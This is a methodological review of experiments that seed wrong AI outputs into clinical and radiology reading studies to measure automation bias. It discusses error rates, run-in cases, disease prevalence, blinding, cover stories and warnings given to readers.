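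In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was too high for the highly sensitive group, at 69.5, but almost exactly right for the others, at 51.

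Following the labels made them look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients alone, who recovered at the same rate in both groups. The unequal treatment also harmed the low-sensitivity group, in which about five more of the 30 patients would have recovered if treated at the higher rate.

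In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0 for everyone. Physicians treated 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. Those who treated more patients tended to rate the drug more highly. A physician who gives a useless drug to nearly everyone sees few untreated patients, and so has little evidence that most patients would have recovered without it.

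Neither experiment included a group without labels, and the label was the only information about each patient, so following it at first was reasonable. But physicians still followed it after dozens of outcomes, which needs explaining. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels were not presented as coming from an AI, which suggests that people generally have difficulty learning from their own selective experience. They also did not tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and acknowledge that physicians might have weighed the outcomes more seriously if they had known it was experimental. Trust in AI does not seem to have driven the result either. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes towards AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

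### A simulated intensive care unit

The most realistic of these experiments took place in a simulation centre in London. Researchers asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a member of the team played the bedside nurse. The physicians prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented, and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

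Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as well raises the share of unsafe recommendations challenged to 92%, leaving about six of 76 unchallenged. The 92% figure assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error. It also includes physicians who would have asked for help anyway, since they requested it in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one.

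These results are more reassuring than those from most written cases, but the design made the AI easier to reject. The errors were extreme, the physicians had already committed to a dose, and a direct question about stopping the AI invites suspicion. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. In many hospitals, a clinician would have to notice the problem without being asked.

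A physician can also reject an unsafe recommendation and still adjust her own dose towards it. Physicians changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. Extreme advice leaves more room for doses to change, so this difference does not show that physicians gave it more weight.

Eye-tracking glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Those 19 looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and thought about the recommendation without rechecking the clinical data. They may already have had the information they needed, because they had assessed each patient before seeing the AI's advice.

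The simulation also included social pressure, which a questionnaire can hardly reproduce. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had first rejected.

### What written cases leave out

A vignette presents facts that someone else has already gathered and judged relevant. Clinicians on a ward have to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and an early AI suggestion can lead them to stop asking. Written cases can show that a physician gave the wrong weight to a fact, but not that the physician would have failed to look for it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing an AI that made suggestions while physicians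 were still questioning the patient in simulated consultations.

The time spent on each case is also artificial. Clinicians in Jabbour's selective-prediction experiment took a median of about 20 minutes for nine patients, including instructions and questionnaires, which leaves roughly two minutes per patient. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* limited physicians to two minutes per case and did not let them return to earlier ones. Haste may increase reliance on AI. A physician responsible for a real patient might check more carefully, or might be even busier.

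Online recruitment also makes it harder to be sure who is answering. Jabbour's team excluded 13 people who had completed the survey unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training. Vinas and colleagues relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors.

The treatment scoring also simplifies practice. Jabbour's team counted antibiotics as an error whenever the final diagnosis did not include pneumonia. But a physician who can't yet rule out pneumonia may sensibly start antibiotics and stop them when test results arrive, so some of the 40% of unneeded treatments without AI may have been reasonable precautions. A doctor who withholds antibiotics in the evening can also prescribe them the next morning if the patient gets worse. A vignette records only the first decision, but the harm to a real patient from a missed treatment depends partly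 on how soon someone corrects it.

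## Choosing how often the AI is wrong, and when

Readers in seeded-error studies often see wrong AI output. In the six studies below, the output was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that readers judged with AI.

| Study | Cases with a wrong AI output | Share | What the wrong output was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 correct cases | 30% | An incorrect BI-RADS category |
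| Pesapane and colleagues | 60 of 200 | 30% | A category moved up or down by one |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | 47% | A missed cancer or a false alarm |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2026) | 3 of 6 patients seen with AI | 50% | At least one mostly wrong prediction out of three |
| Lyell and colleagues | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | 50% | A missing warning together with a false one |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 10 of 20 | 50% | A false alarm |

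The aneurysm figure is an inference. The nine readers formed three groups, and each group's results cover 30 readings of scans with false alarms, which implies three readers per group and ten such scans.

The error rate also depends on whether it is counted by case or by output. Jabbour's model made three predictions per patient, so each clinician saw 18 AI predictions. The 28 mostly wrong predictions belonged to 23 patients, so on average about 3.7 of the 18 came from that set, or 20%. Lyell's students entered several medicines per scenario, and the system in effect judged each one. If the short scenarios had three medicines and the long ones eight, the system was wrong about 6 of 28 medicines, or 21%. On that assumption, both studies have an error rate of 50% by case and about 20% by output.

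### Error rates of tools in use

In Dratsch's study, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Sánchez objects that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and Pesapane's team concede the same about their own 30% error rate. Whether the objection holds depends on which error rate one compares.

Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) reports a test of a commercial mammography AI at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers ran the software on 26,693 digital mammography examinations from 2010 to 2019 and used a state cancer registry to find which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The software rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk, so its error rate depends on whether "intermediate" counts as positive. Sánchez gives comparable figures for the Epic Sepsis Model, an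 alert system that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays.

| System | Diseased cases it missed | Healthy cases it flagged | All outputs that were wrong | Negative outputs that were wrong | Positive outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib's test set | 35% | 70% | 47% | 70% | 35% |
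| Mammography AI, only elevated risk positive | 26% | 14% | 14% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Mammography AI, intermediate risk also positive | 6% | 42% | 41% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 67% | 17% | 20% | 5% | 88% |

Some of these percentages were calculated from the published ones. The calculation implies that about 0.55% of the mammography examinations showed cancer and about 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis.

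An overall error rate of 30% is not extreme. The mammography AI is wrong less often than that at one threshold and more often at the other. But almost all of its errors are false alarms. At the high threshold, only about one in 500 of its negative outputs misses a cancer, whereas 14 of the 20 negative outputs in Taib's set did. Taib's readers therefore saw false reassurance hundreds of times more often than radiologists using such a tool in screening would, while false alarms made up a smaller share of the positive outputs they saw.

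Neither comparison fits Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments well, because a wrong BI-RADS category can still lead to the right recall decision. Their 30% error rate may correspond to a much lower rate of wrong advice on what to do next. The UCLA figures also come from running the software on archived images, so they don't show how radiologists would have responded to it.

### Precision and suspicion

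Seeding more errors makes the estimate of excess error more precise, but with diminishing returns. In a set of 60 cases, raising the share of wrong outputs from 5% (3 cases) to 30% (18 cases) reduces the standard error by about 59%. Going from 30% to 50% (30 cases) reduces the remaining standard error by only about 23%, and by less if readers differ a lot in how easily the AI misleads them.

Jabbour's team said they used mostly wrong predictions for half the patients to increase statistical power. They aimed for 250 clinicians, enough to detect a 10% fall in diagnostic accuracy. If they had used such predictions for only one patient in six, they would have needed about 625 clinicians for the same precision, assuming a within-reader correlation of 0.1.

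The drawback is that a radiologist who has noticed several of the AI's mistakes will probably check its next output more carefully. Her average over the whole study then understates how often she would follow a wrong output from a system she had no reason to doubt.

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how far her opinion might move. Suppose she begins with a belief about the AI's accuracy that is worth 20 past cases, 18 correct and 2 wrong. If she learns after each case whether the AI was right, her estimate becomes:

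estimated accuracy = (18 + correct outputs seen) ÷ (20 + all outputs seen)

Her estimate starts at 90% and falls to 77% (46 ÷ 60) after 28 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones. If a run-in of ten correct cases comes first, as in Dratsch's experiment, her estimate is 93% (28 ÷ 30) at the start of the main part of the study and 80% (56 ÷ 70) at the end.

The run-in changes her final estimate of the AI's accuracy by only three percentage points, but that can greatly affect how often she defers if she is close to the point where she would stop. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own and, when she and the AI disagree, sides with whichever she thinks is more accurate. If the errors are spread evenly and there is no run-in, her estimate of the AI falls to 80% after 20 cases, so she would be inclined to defer on about six of the 12 wrong outputs. With a run-in, it falls to 80% only after all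 40 cases, so she would be inclined to defer on all 12.

The result also depends on how firmly she holds her first opinion. If a large validation study had convinced her that the AI was 90% accurate, and she gave that study the weight of 1,000 cases, the same 40 outputs would lower her estimate only to 89%. A claim of high accuracy can preserve trust through an entire experiment. Without such a claim, a short study can change her opinion nearly as much as a long one. Six patients, three of them with wrong output, would lower her estimate from 90% to 81%.

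The calculation assumes that readers get feedback, which most of these studies don't give. Without it, a reader can count only the errors she recognises. If she spots 4 of the 12 wrong outputs and takes the other 8 for correct ones, her estimate of the AI's accuracy ends at 54 ÷ 60, or 90%, where it began. The readers whom the AI misleads most are therefore the least likely to become wary of it. This would explain why Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy so highly. The choice of cases also affects how wary readers become, because they will notice a false output on an obvious tumour but may miss one on a faint tumour.

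Sánchez describes Dratsch's ten opening cases, all of which the AI got right, as a way to establish the system's credibility. There is a reasonable case for this, since clinicians who have used a good product for months will have seen far more than ten correct outputs in a row. But their product stays good, whereas the AI's accuracy in the experiment fell from 100% to 70% without warning. A system that is right 70% of the time would get ten cases in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the opening cases gave readers misleading evidence about the system they were about to use. The closest clinical parallel is probably a product that deteriorates after a software update. If a study is simulating a product with a stable error rate, opening cases like these may well make readers rely on the AI more than they otherwise would.

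### When the failure comes

Human-factors researchers studied the timing of automation failures long before radiologists did. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. The researchers attributed this to complacency, a state in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it seems to be working. When monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently under both conditions.

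If this carries over to medicine, the spacing of the seeded errors matters as well as their number. Three wrong outputs in every block of ten cases would resemble constant reliability, and readers might monitor the AI less than if some blocks had no errors and others had six. But it may not carry over, because most readers in an experiment have only one task.

Failures in those sessions could occur repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested what happens when the automation fails just once. One group in a flight simulator tracked a target, managed fuel and watched the engines at the same time. Another group only watched the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching for an occasional signal.

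Participants doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of the 30-minute session than in the last 10. The vigilance group showed the same decline, but participants who only watched the engines did equally well early and late.

It is hard to say which group radiologists in a reader study most resemble. They do one complex task, like the engine-monitoring group, but screening mammography is also a long search for something that seldom appears, like a vigilance task. If their attention declines, AI errors late in the session will mislead them more often, while growing suspicion of the AI would have the opposite effect. The two effects could cancel out, so even if AI errors mislead readers at a constant rate throughout the session,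 that does not prove that neither occurred.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Lyell and Coiera later concluded that automation bias also occurs in people with a single task. Both conclusions can be right if competing tasks mainly reduce checking, while a persuasive wrong answer can mislead even someone paying full attention. If so, a quiet laboratory session would show readers accepting false findings but would underestimate how often a busy radiologist fails to search an image that the AI left unmarked.

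In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared two kinds of first failure after people had repeatedly used an aid that worked correctly. The aid gave either incorrect advice, which they link to automation bias, or no advice, which they link to complacency. A mammography team could do the same by giving every radiologist a run of correct outputs and then randomly choosing whether the first failure is a false mark or a missing one. Because the team would compare only first failures, suspicion from earlier ones could not affect the results.

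None of the clinical studies in the first table set out to compare different AI error rates, so they give no direct evidence on whether clinicians would follow wrong output more often when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases than when it is wrong in 30%. Comparing results across studies doesn't help much, because the studies also differ in readers, cases and types of error.

Qazi's trial of advice from a language model comes closer, because one group saw planted errors in the advice for three of six vignettes (50%) and the other saw none (0%). Comparing the groups on the three vignettes without planted errors would show whether seeing bad advice had made physicians doubt good advice or check it more carefully. The published average covers all six vignettes, so it hides any such effect. Separate results for those three vignettes would still not show whether wrong advice is more persuasive when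 it is rare, because the 0% group never saw any.

### How common the disease is

Study designers choose the share of diseased patients in the test set separately from the AI's error rate, and that share can affect readers even when they work without AI. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe on Gommers's eye-tracking experiment. Wolfe writes that prevalence significantly affects how people search, and that they miss more as it falls. He says about 0.4% of North American screening mammograms show cancer, whereas half of Gommers's did. Even if an AI removed half of all screening mammograms as normal without missing a cancer, prevalence among the rest would only double to 0.8%.

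When disease is rare, readers may stop searching sooner, or they may search just as thoroughly but demand stronger evidence before they call a case abnormal. Decision theory gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors:

required likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common an appearance is among diseased cases than among healthy ones. If a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are equally bad, the required ratio is 1 at the laboratory prevalence of 50% and 249 at the screening prevalence of 0.4%. Radiologists regard a missed cancer as much worse, which lowers the required ratio in both settings. But if they weigh the two errors the same way in both, the ratio required in screening is still 249 times the ratio required in the laboratory.

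Gommers's unaided readers had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 89.0%. A standard model of signal detection treats readers' suspicion as two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy cases and one for cancers, and these results put the centres of the curves 2.13 standard deviations apart. If the same readers raised their threshold for calling a case cancer until their specificity reached 95%, their sensitivity would drop to about 69%, although they would be no worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. If they also searched less, they would miss more cancers than the fall in false alarms could explain, and the curves would move closer together. Researchers can therefore use both error rates to check whether readers have changed their threshold or become worse at telling cancers from healthy cases.

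Laboratory studies differ on whether AI changes readers' threshold for calling a case abnormal in a cancer-rich set. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as would be expected if readers had been calling too many cases abnormal and the AI made them stricter. In Gommers's experiment, sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly with AI, which is no sign of a stricter threshold. Neither comparison isolates the effect of prevalence, because each team varied whether readers had AI and kept the share of cancers the same.

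Ordinary screening does not isolate the effect of prevalence either. The radiologists whose original reports UCLA examined had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.3%, both higher than those of Gommers's unaided readers, although cancer was about 90 times rarer in the examinations they read. This is weak evidence against Wolfe's claim because the two groups read different images, and Gommers's readers had no access to earlier examinations or other clinical data. To test the effect of prevalence, researchers would need to place the same cancers in a set with few other cancers and in a set with many, and randomly assign readers to one or the other.

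Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long to first look at the cancer with AI as without it (3.8 seconds against 3.4, not a significant difference). They suggest that the readers began with their usual search while considering the AI's category for the whole examination, and concentrated on the marked areas only after clicking a button to show them. If so, a reader may treat that category like prevalence, as information about how likely the woman is to have cancer. In screening, a low category would make cancer even less likely than usual, which gives the reader a good reason to search less.

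A high prevalence of disease probably makes a study underestimate omission errors. Forty of the 60 mammograms in Taib's set showed cancer. Readers who realised that most of the women had cancer would have had reason to keep looking when the AI marked nothing. The same expectation makes a false alarm more believable, so the study may overestimate commission errors. Comparing the results with unaided readings of the same set removes any effect of prevalence that is equal in both conditions, but not any effect on how readers interpret the absence of an AI mark.

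### Building the timing into the study

Randomising the order of cases for each reader prevents one difficult image from always coming first or last. Jabbour's team did this for the six patients shown with AI. They also assigned patients in blocks of 90 clinicians, so that each of the 23 patients with mostly wrong predictions appeared 11 or 12 times per block. Such procedures need checking. After collecting the data, the team discovered that some clinicians had seen the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it. Leaving out the second encounter did not change the results.

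A random order alone rarely creates a long run of correct outputs. If k of N outputs are wrong, the first wrong one comes on average at position:

(N + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

If cases appear in random order, readers see the AI's first error at about the third case on average when the AI is wrong on 12 of 40 cases, and at about the fourteenth when it is wrong on 2. Researchers who want to know how a run-in of correct AI output affects reliance should therefore randomly assign readers to run-ins of different lengths, such as 0, 10 or 30 cases, and vary which mammogram carries the first error.

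Random order spreads the effects of learning and fatigue over all the cases without removing them. To measure them, researchers can add the trial number, t, to the logistic model described earlier:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁W + β₂t + β₃(W × t) + uᵢ + vⱼ

W equals 1 when the AI output is wrong and 0 when the reader works unaided. β₂ measures changes that occur without AI, such as fatigue, and β₃ measures how much more or less misleading wrong output becomes during the session. A negative β₃ would suggest that readers are growing wary. Separating the two effects requires unaided cases throughout the session or a separate unaided group. Replacing t in the interaction with the number of wrong outputs the reader has already seen tests more directly whether readers learn from the AI's errors.

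Researchers can also report separately how each reader responded to their first wrong output, when no earlier seeded error could have made them suspicious. This estimate will be imprecise. If 16 of 27 radiologists followed the first wrong output, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 41% to 78%. Reported alongside the full results, though, it could show whether readers followed wrong outputs much more often at the start than on average.

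The most informative addition would be a second error rate. In a 60-case study, the AI could be wrong on 6 cases (10%) for one group of readers, and on the same 6 plus 12 others (30%) for a second group. If the researchers assigned readers to the groups at random, any difference on the 6 shared cases would come from the 12 additional errors. The researchers could also compare the groups on the 42 cases where the AI was correct for both, to see whether more frequent errors made readers reject good advice. Both groups would see the same number of cancers, so prevalence could not explain the result.

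Comparing two error rates in separate groups takes more readers than most teams recruit. Suppose wrong output misleads readers on 50% of the cases both groups read at the lower error rate and 35% at the higher one. With a within-reader correlation of 0.1, a study would need about 42 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pesapane's experiment had six readers and Taib's had ten. Adding a third error rate would require more readers, but it would let researchers check whether reliance changes steadily with the error rate before they extend the trend to the lower rates of clinical practice. Very low rates are impractical to test in a laboratory session, and studying them may require inserting test cases into clinical worklists.

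## What readers are told

A reader's opinion of an AI system depends on its outputs and on what the researchers say about it before the first case. Researchers must hide which outputs are false, because a false output can't mislead a radiologist who knows it is false. They can also hide several other things, and hiding each one protects the results from a different bias.

### What researchers can hide

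Every seeded-error study has to hide which cases contain the errors from its readers, and sometimes from its own staff. In the chest radiograph experiment *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), the experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call and wrote down the radiologist's answer. The experimenter did not know which patients had cancer and so could not reveal a false result by tone of voice.

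Hiding the number of errors stops readers from counting towards a known total. A radiologist who knows that 12 of 40 outputs are wrong may accept everything after finding the twelfth, or start rejecting correct outputs near the end because she has found only three. The same applies to the number of cancers, which is why the radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* were not told what proportion of the women had cancer.

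Readers who know only that the study includes planted errors may still treat the session as a search for them. They will probably check more carefully than they would in a clinic, and the study will underestimate automation bias.

When the AI system is fictitious, researchers usually hide that too, because readers have no reason to give categories made up by a colleague as much weight as the output of validated software. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues explicitly told participants that a real AI would support them, to avoid suspicion. Studies of working AI products don't need this deception.

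Finally, researchers try to hide the study's purpose, because a radiologist who knows that it measures overreliance can protect her reputation by disagreeing with the AI more often than usual. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal a study's purpose. To avoid them, researchers often use a cover story, a plausible but incomplete or false account of the purpose. The most common cover story is that the study is evaluating the software.

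The experts who set the reference standard and the people who score free-text answers also need blinding. If the experts can see the AI output, they may adopt its mistake. A reader who follows the same mistake then gets credit for a correct answer, and the bias does not show up in the results. Scorers can overstate the bias, because a scorer who knows that a physician saw flawed advice may read an ambiguous answer as a sign that the advice influenced the physician. For this reason, the scorers in Qazi's trial of language-model advice did not know which group each answer came from.

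A fixed scoring rule removes the need for judgement, but it can count a wrong answer as correct. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues counted any rejection of a false diagnosis as correct and any acceptance as an error. A physician who replaced the false diagnosis with a different wrong one therefore scored as correct.

### Instructions compared

Lyell and colleagues presented their prescribing experiment as an evaluation of a system under development. They told the students that the alerts had been "highly accurate" in initial testing but occasionally incorrect. The students were told to always check the alerts against the drug reference and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. The researchers did not say which kinds of prescribing error the system looked for, so when no alert appeared, a student could not tell whether the system had checked for a particular error.

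Half of the possible alerts were false, so "occasionally" was an understatement. The researchers also gave slightly different instructions for the control scenarios, advising students to use the reference to find errors. That reminder may have lowered the unaided error rate a little, and so raised the excess error.

| Study | What the researchers told readers | What they withheld or misstated |
|---|---|---|
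| Lyell and colleagues | The alerts are accurate but sometimes wrong, so check them | Half of the possible alerts were false |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A newly developed AI product suggests the categories | The system did not exist |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | A real AI gives the suggestions | The researchers wrote them, with 8 of 30 wrong |
| Pesapane and colleagues | An AI gives the recommendations | The researchers had altered 30% of them |
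| Bernstein and colleagues | Each session tests a different AI program | One invented set of results served for every session |
| *Do as AI say* | The advice comes from an AI or from a named radiologist | Human experts wrote all of it, with 2 of 8 diagnoses wrong |

Taib and colleagues do not report in their abstract what their readers knew about the AI's errors. The product was real, so nobody had to deceive readers about its existence. However, researchers can mislead readers without saying anything false, by choosing which errors to show them. A reader who had heard that the product performs well would not have expected it to miss 14 of 40 cancers, and would have trusted it more when it flagged nothing than this set of mammograms justified. Researchers who use a real product's errors therefore need to report their instructions to readers as fully as those who invent a system.

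### Keeping or deleting the AI result

Most teams give all readers the same instructions, so they cannot measure how much the instructions matter, but Bernstein's team varied them. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each film "normal" or "abnormal". It labelled four cancer patients' films normal and eight healthy patients' films abnormal, and labelled the other 78 correctly.

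The labels were identical in all three sessions. In one of the first two sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that they would keep the AI's results for the evaluation, and in the other that they would not. About half the radiologists had the "keep" session first. In the third session, the researchers again said that they would keep the results, and the screen also showed a box around the suspicious area on every film labelled abnormal.

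| | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 films falsely labelled normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded scans (8 films falsely labelled abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

False labels clearly misled the radiologists. When they were told the results would be kept, the excess error was 30 percentage points for omission and 35 for commission. The effect of the instruction is much less certain. When they were told the results would be deleted, the omission rate was 6.3 points lower (not significant, p = 0.13) and the commission rate was 5.5 points lower (significant, p = 0.03). But the analysis covers only five radiologists, who made 20 decisions per session on the falsely reassuring films and 40 on the false alarms, so the differences amount to about one and two decisions, respectively.

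Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI when the disagreement stays on file, because a lawyer might later find it. This is plausible, but the experiment could not create that risk. The films came from an archive, and the readers knew they were taking part in research. They had also been told that Bernstein and a senior thoracic radiologist, the vice chair of research, would compare their performance. If keeping the results made a difference, concern about a senior colleague reviewing the disagreements could explain it just as well as fear of a lawsuit.

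The boxes' apparent benefit is also hard to interpret. Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% on films that had no box because the AI had called them normal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other films, leaving more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time.

They also argue that the true effect of wrong output is probably larger in practice, partly because they planted errors on films that radiologists were likely to read correctly. That reasoning is doubtful, because wrong output can do the most harm on films that almost everyone would otherwise read correctly. The films of the eight healthy patients also don't fit that description, since the radiologists were wrong about half the time on them without any AI.

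### Naming the source of the advice

Gaube's team varied the name on the advice in their experiment comparing AI with human sources. The 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong for two randomly chosen cases. Half the instructions credited the advice to "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, and the other half to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field".

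Each participant saw only one source, which is a simple way to hide a study's purpose without telling another lie. The researchers reasoned that if participants had seen both, some would have guessed that the study was about attitudes to AI and adjusted their ratings to match their opinions.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly change how often they reached the right diagnosis. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine showed no significant difference on either measure. A researcher who looked only at the radiologists' ratings would have concluded that they were wary of AI, and missed that they relied on its advice about as much as on a colleague's.

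The evidence that the label made no difference to diagnoses is weaker than the evidence that wrong advice affected them. The model's estimate for the label corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4 in both groups. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.2, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Gaube's team also describe some physicians as "susceptible" because they followed both pieces of wrong advice (28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians). Two cases are too few to show that a physician is more susceptible than others. Among radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and 44% followed it once. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of following each piece, we would expect 25% to follow both, 25% to follow neither and 50% to follow one, which is close to what happened.

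Researchers can also use labels to tell readers who made a real judgement. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. On each mammogram they saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. All the boxes looked alike. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second readers whether the first reader was the AI or a human.

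The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings each, so the denominator apparently includes readings with no error to correct. The comparison is still fair because disclosure was randomized across cases. The abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but both figures combine AI and human first readers. Learning that a colleague had drawn the boxes may have contributed just as much to the increase.

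Sossavi and colleagues also found that, among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They interpret this as second readers scrutinizing AI more closely. But the AI and the radiologists each made their own errors, and these may have differed in how obvious they were. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's boxes around benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), but only 21% of those around benign masses. If the AI made more of the obvious errors, second readers would have corrected it more often even without knowing it was an AI. Gaube's design rules this out because the advice was the same under both labels.

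### Whether to warn readers

Lyell's warning told students to do the checking that people with automation bias fail to do. This doesn't spoil the test, because clinical users also hear from manufacturers, trainers and colleagues that their tools make mistakes. A study without such a warning measures how people behave with a system they have no stated reason to doubt. A general warning also rules out the objection that participants didn't know they were supposed to check.

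Some researchers go further and reproduce the training clinicians would get. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study with 22 readers, the vendor supplied a 10-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the truth. Sossavi's second readers reviewed ten sample cases and a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Such training is more useful than a sentence of caution because it shows readers where the system tends to go wrong. In a seeded-error study, though, practice cases that reflect the product's usual accuracy can mislead readers just as a run-in of correct cases can.

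Bernstein's team told radiologists that each AI program had an area under the curve above 0.85, a claim that was both reassuring and true. The sham AI caught 41 of 45 cancers and cleared 37 of 45 healthy patients. For a system that gives only yes-or-no answers, the area under the curve is the average of those two rates, which here is 0.87. For most other teams, quoting a product's published accuracy would misdescribe their own test set.

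Every group in Lyell's experiment received the warning, so its effect is unknown. Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment is a more direct test because it varied what participants were told before they read the mammograms. One group watched a video of experts describing the strengths of medical AI, a second watched one about its pitfalls, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched no video. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly among the four groups.

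This result suggests that a short, general warning has little effect, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. With groups this small and a within-reader correlation of 0.1, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 23 percentage points.

Researchers testing a warning need to check how it affects readers' responses to correct output as well as wrong output. If it lowers agreement with wrong suggestions from 60% to 50% and agreement with correct ones from 90% to 80%, readers have become more sceptical of both and may be no better at telling good advice from bad.

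A study could also warn readers that many of the outputs are false. No clinician hears this about a working product, so the results would provide little evidence about ordinary use. The warning could still be valuable as an extra condition, because it shows how many errors readers can catch when they are looking for them. Suppose readers miss 30% of tumours unaided, 60% with false reassurance under ordinary instructions, and 35% with the same false reassurance after the warning. Most of the excess error then comes from readers not making checks they were able to make. If the last figure is 55% instead, the false output is persuasive even to readers who are on guard, and telling clinicians to be careful will not help much.

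### Readers who see through the cover story

Experienced clinicians may notice that a supposedly excellent system keeps making odd mistakes. After the study, researchers can check for suspicion with increasingly specific questions. They might first ask what the participant thought the study was about, then whether anything about the AI seemed strange, and finally whether the participant believed it was real. Starting with the last question would invite people to claim a suspicion they never had.

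One of Bernstein's six radiologists did not fully believe the cover story and correctly guessed that the experimenter might be interested in the readers' behaviour. This radiologist also had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting the results. The researchers excluded the radiologist from the analysis.

Excluding suspicious readers can itself bias the results. A reader may become suspicious because she has caught several false outputs, and excluding her then removes someone who resisted the AI well. This matters a great deal in a small study. Including the excluded radiologist's decisions would have lowered the omission rate with kept results from 33% to about 28% if the radiologist had rejected all four false "normal" labels, or raised it to about 44% if the radiologist had followed all four. Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the exclusion rule before collecting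 data, having someone who has not seen the reader's answers apply it, and reporting the results with and without the excluded readers.

Participants can also warn one another. Bernstein's radiologists worked at one site and the study ran from September 2020 to January 2022, so a radiologist who learned of the deception could have told the others. The researchers explained the deception only after the study had ended for everyone.

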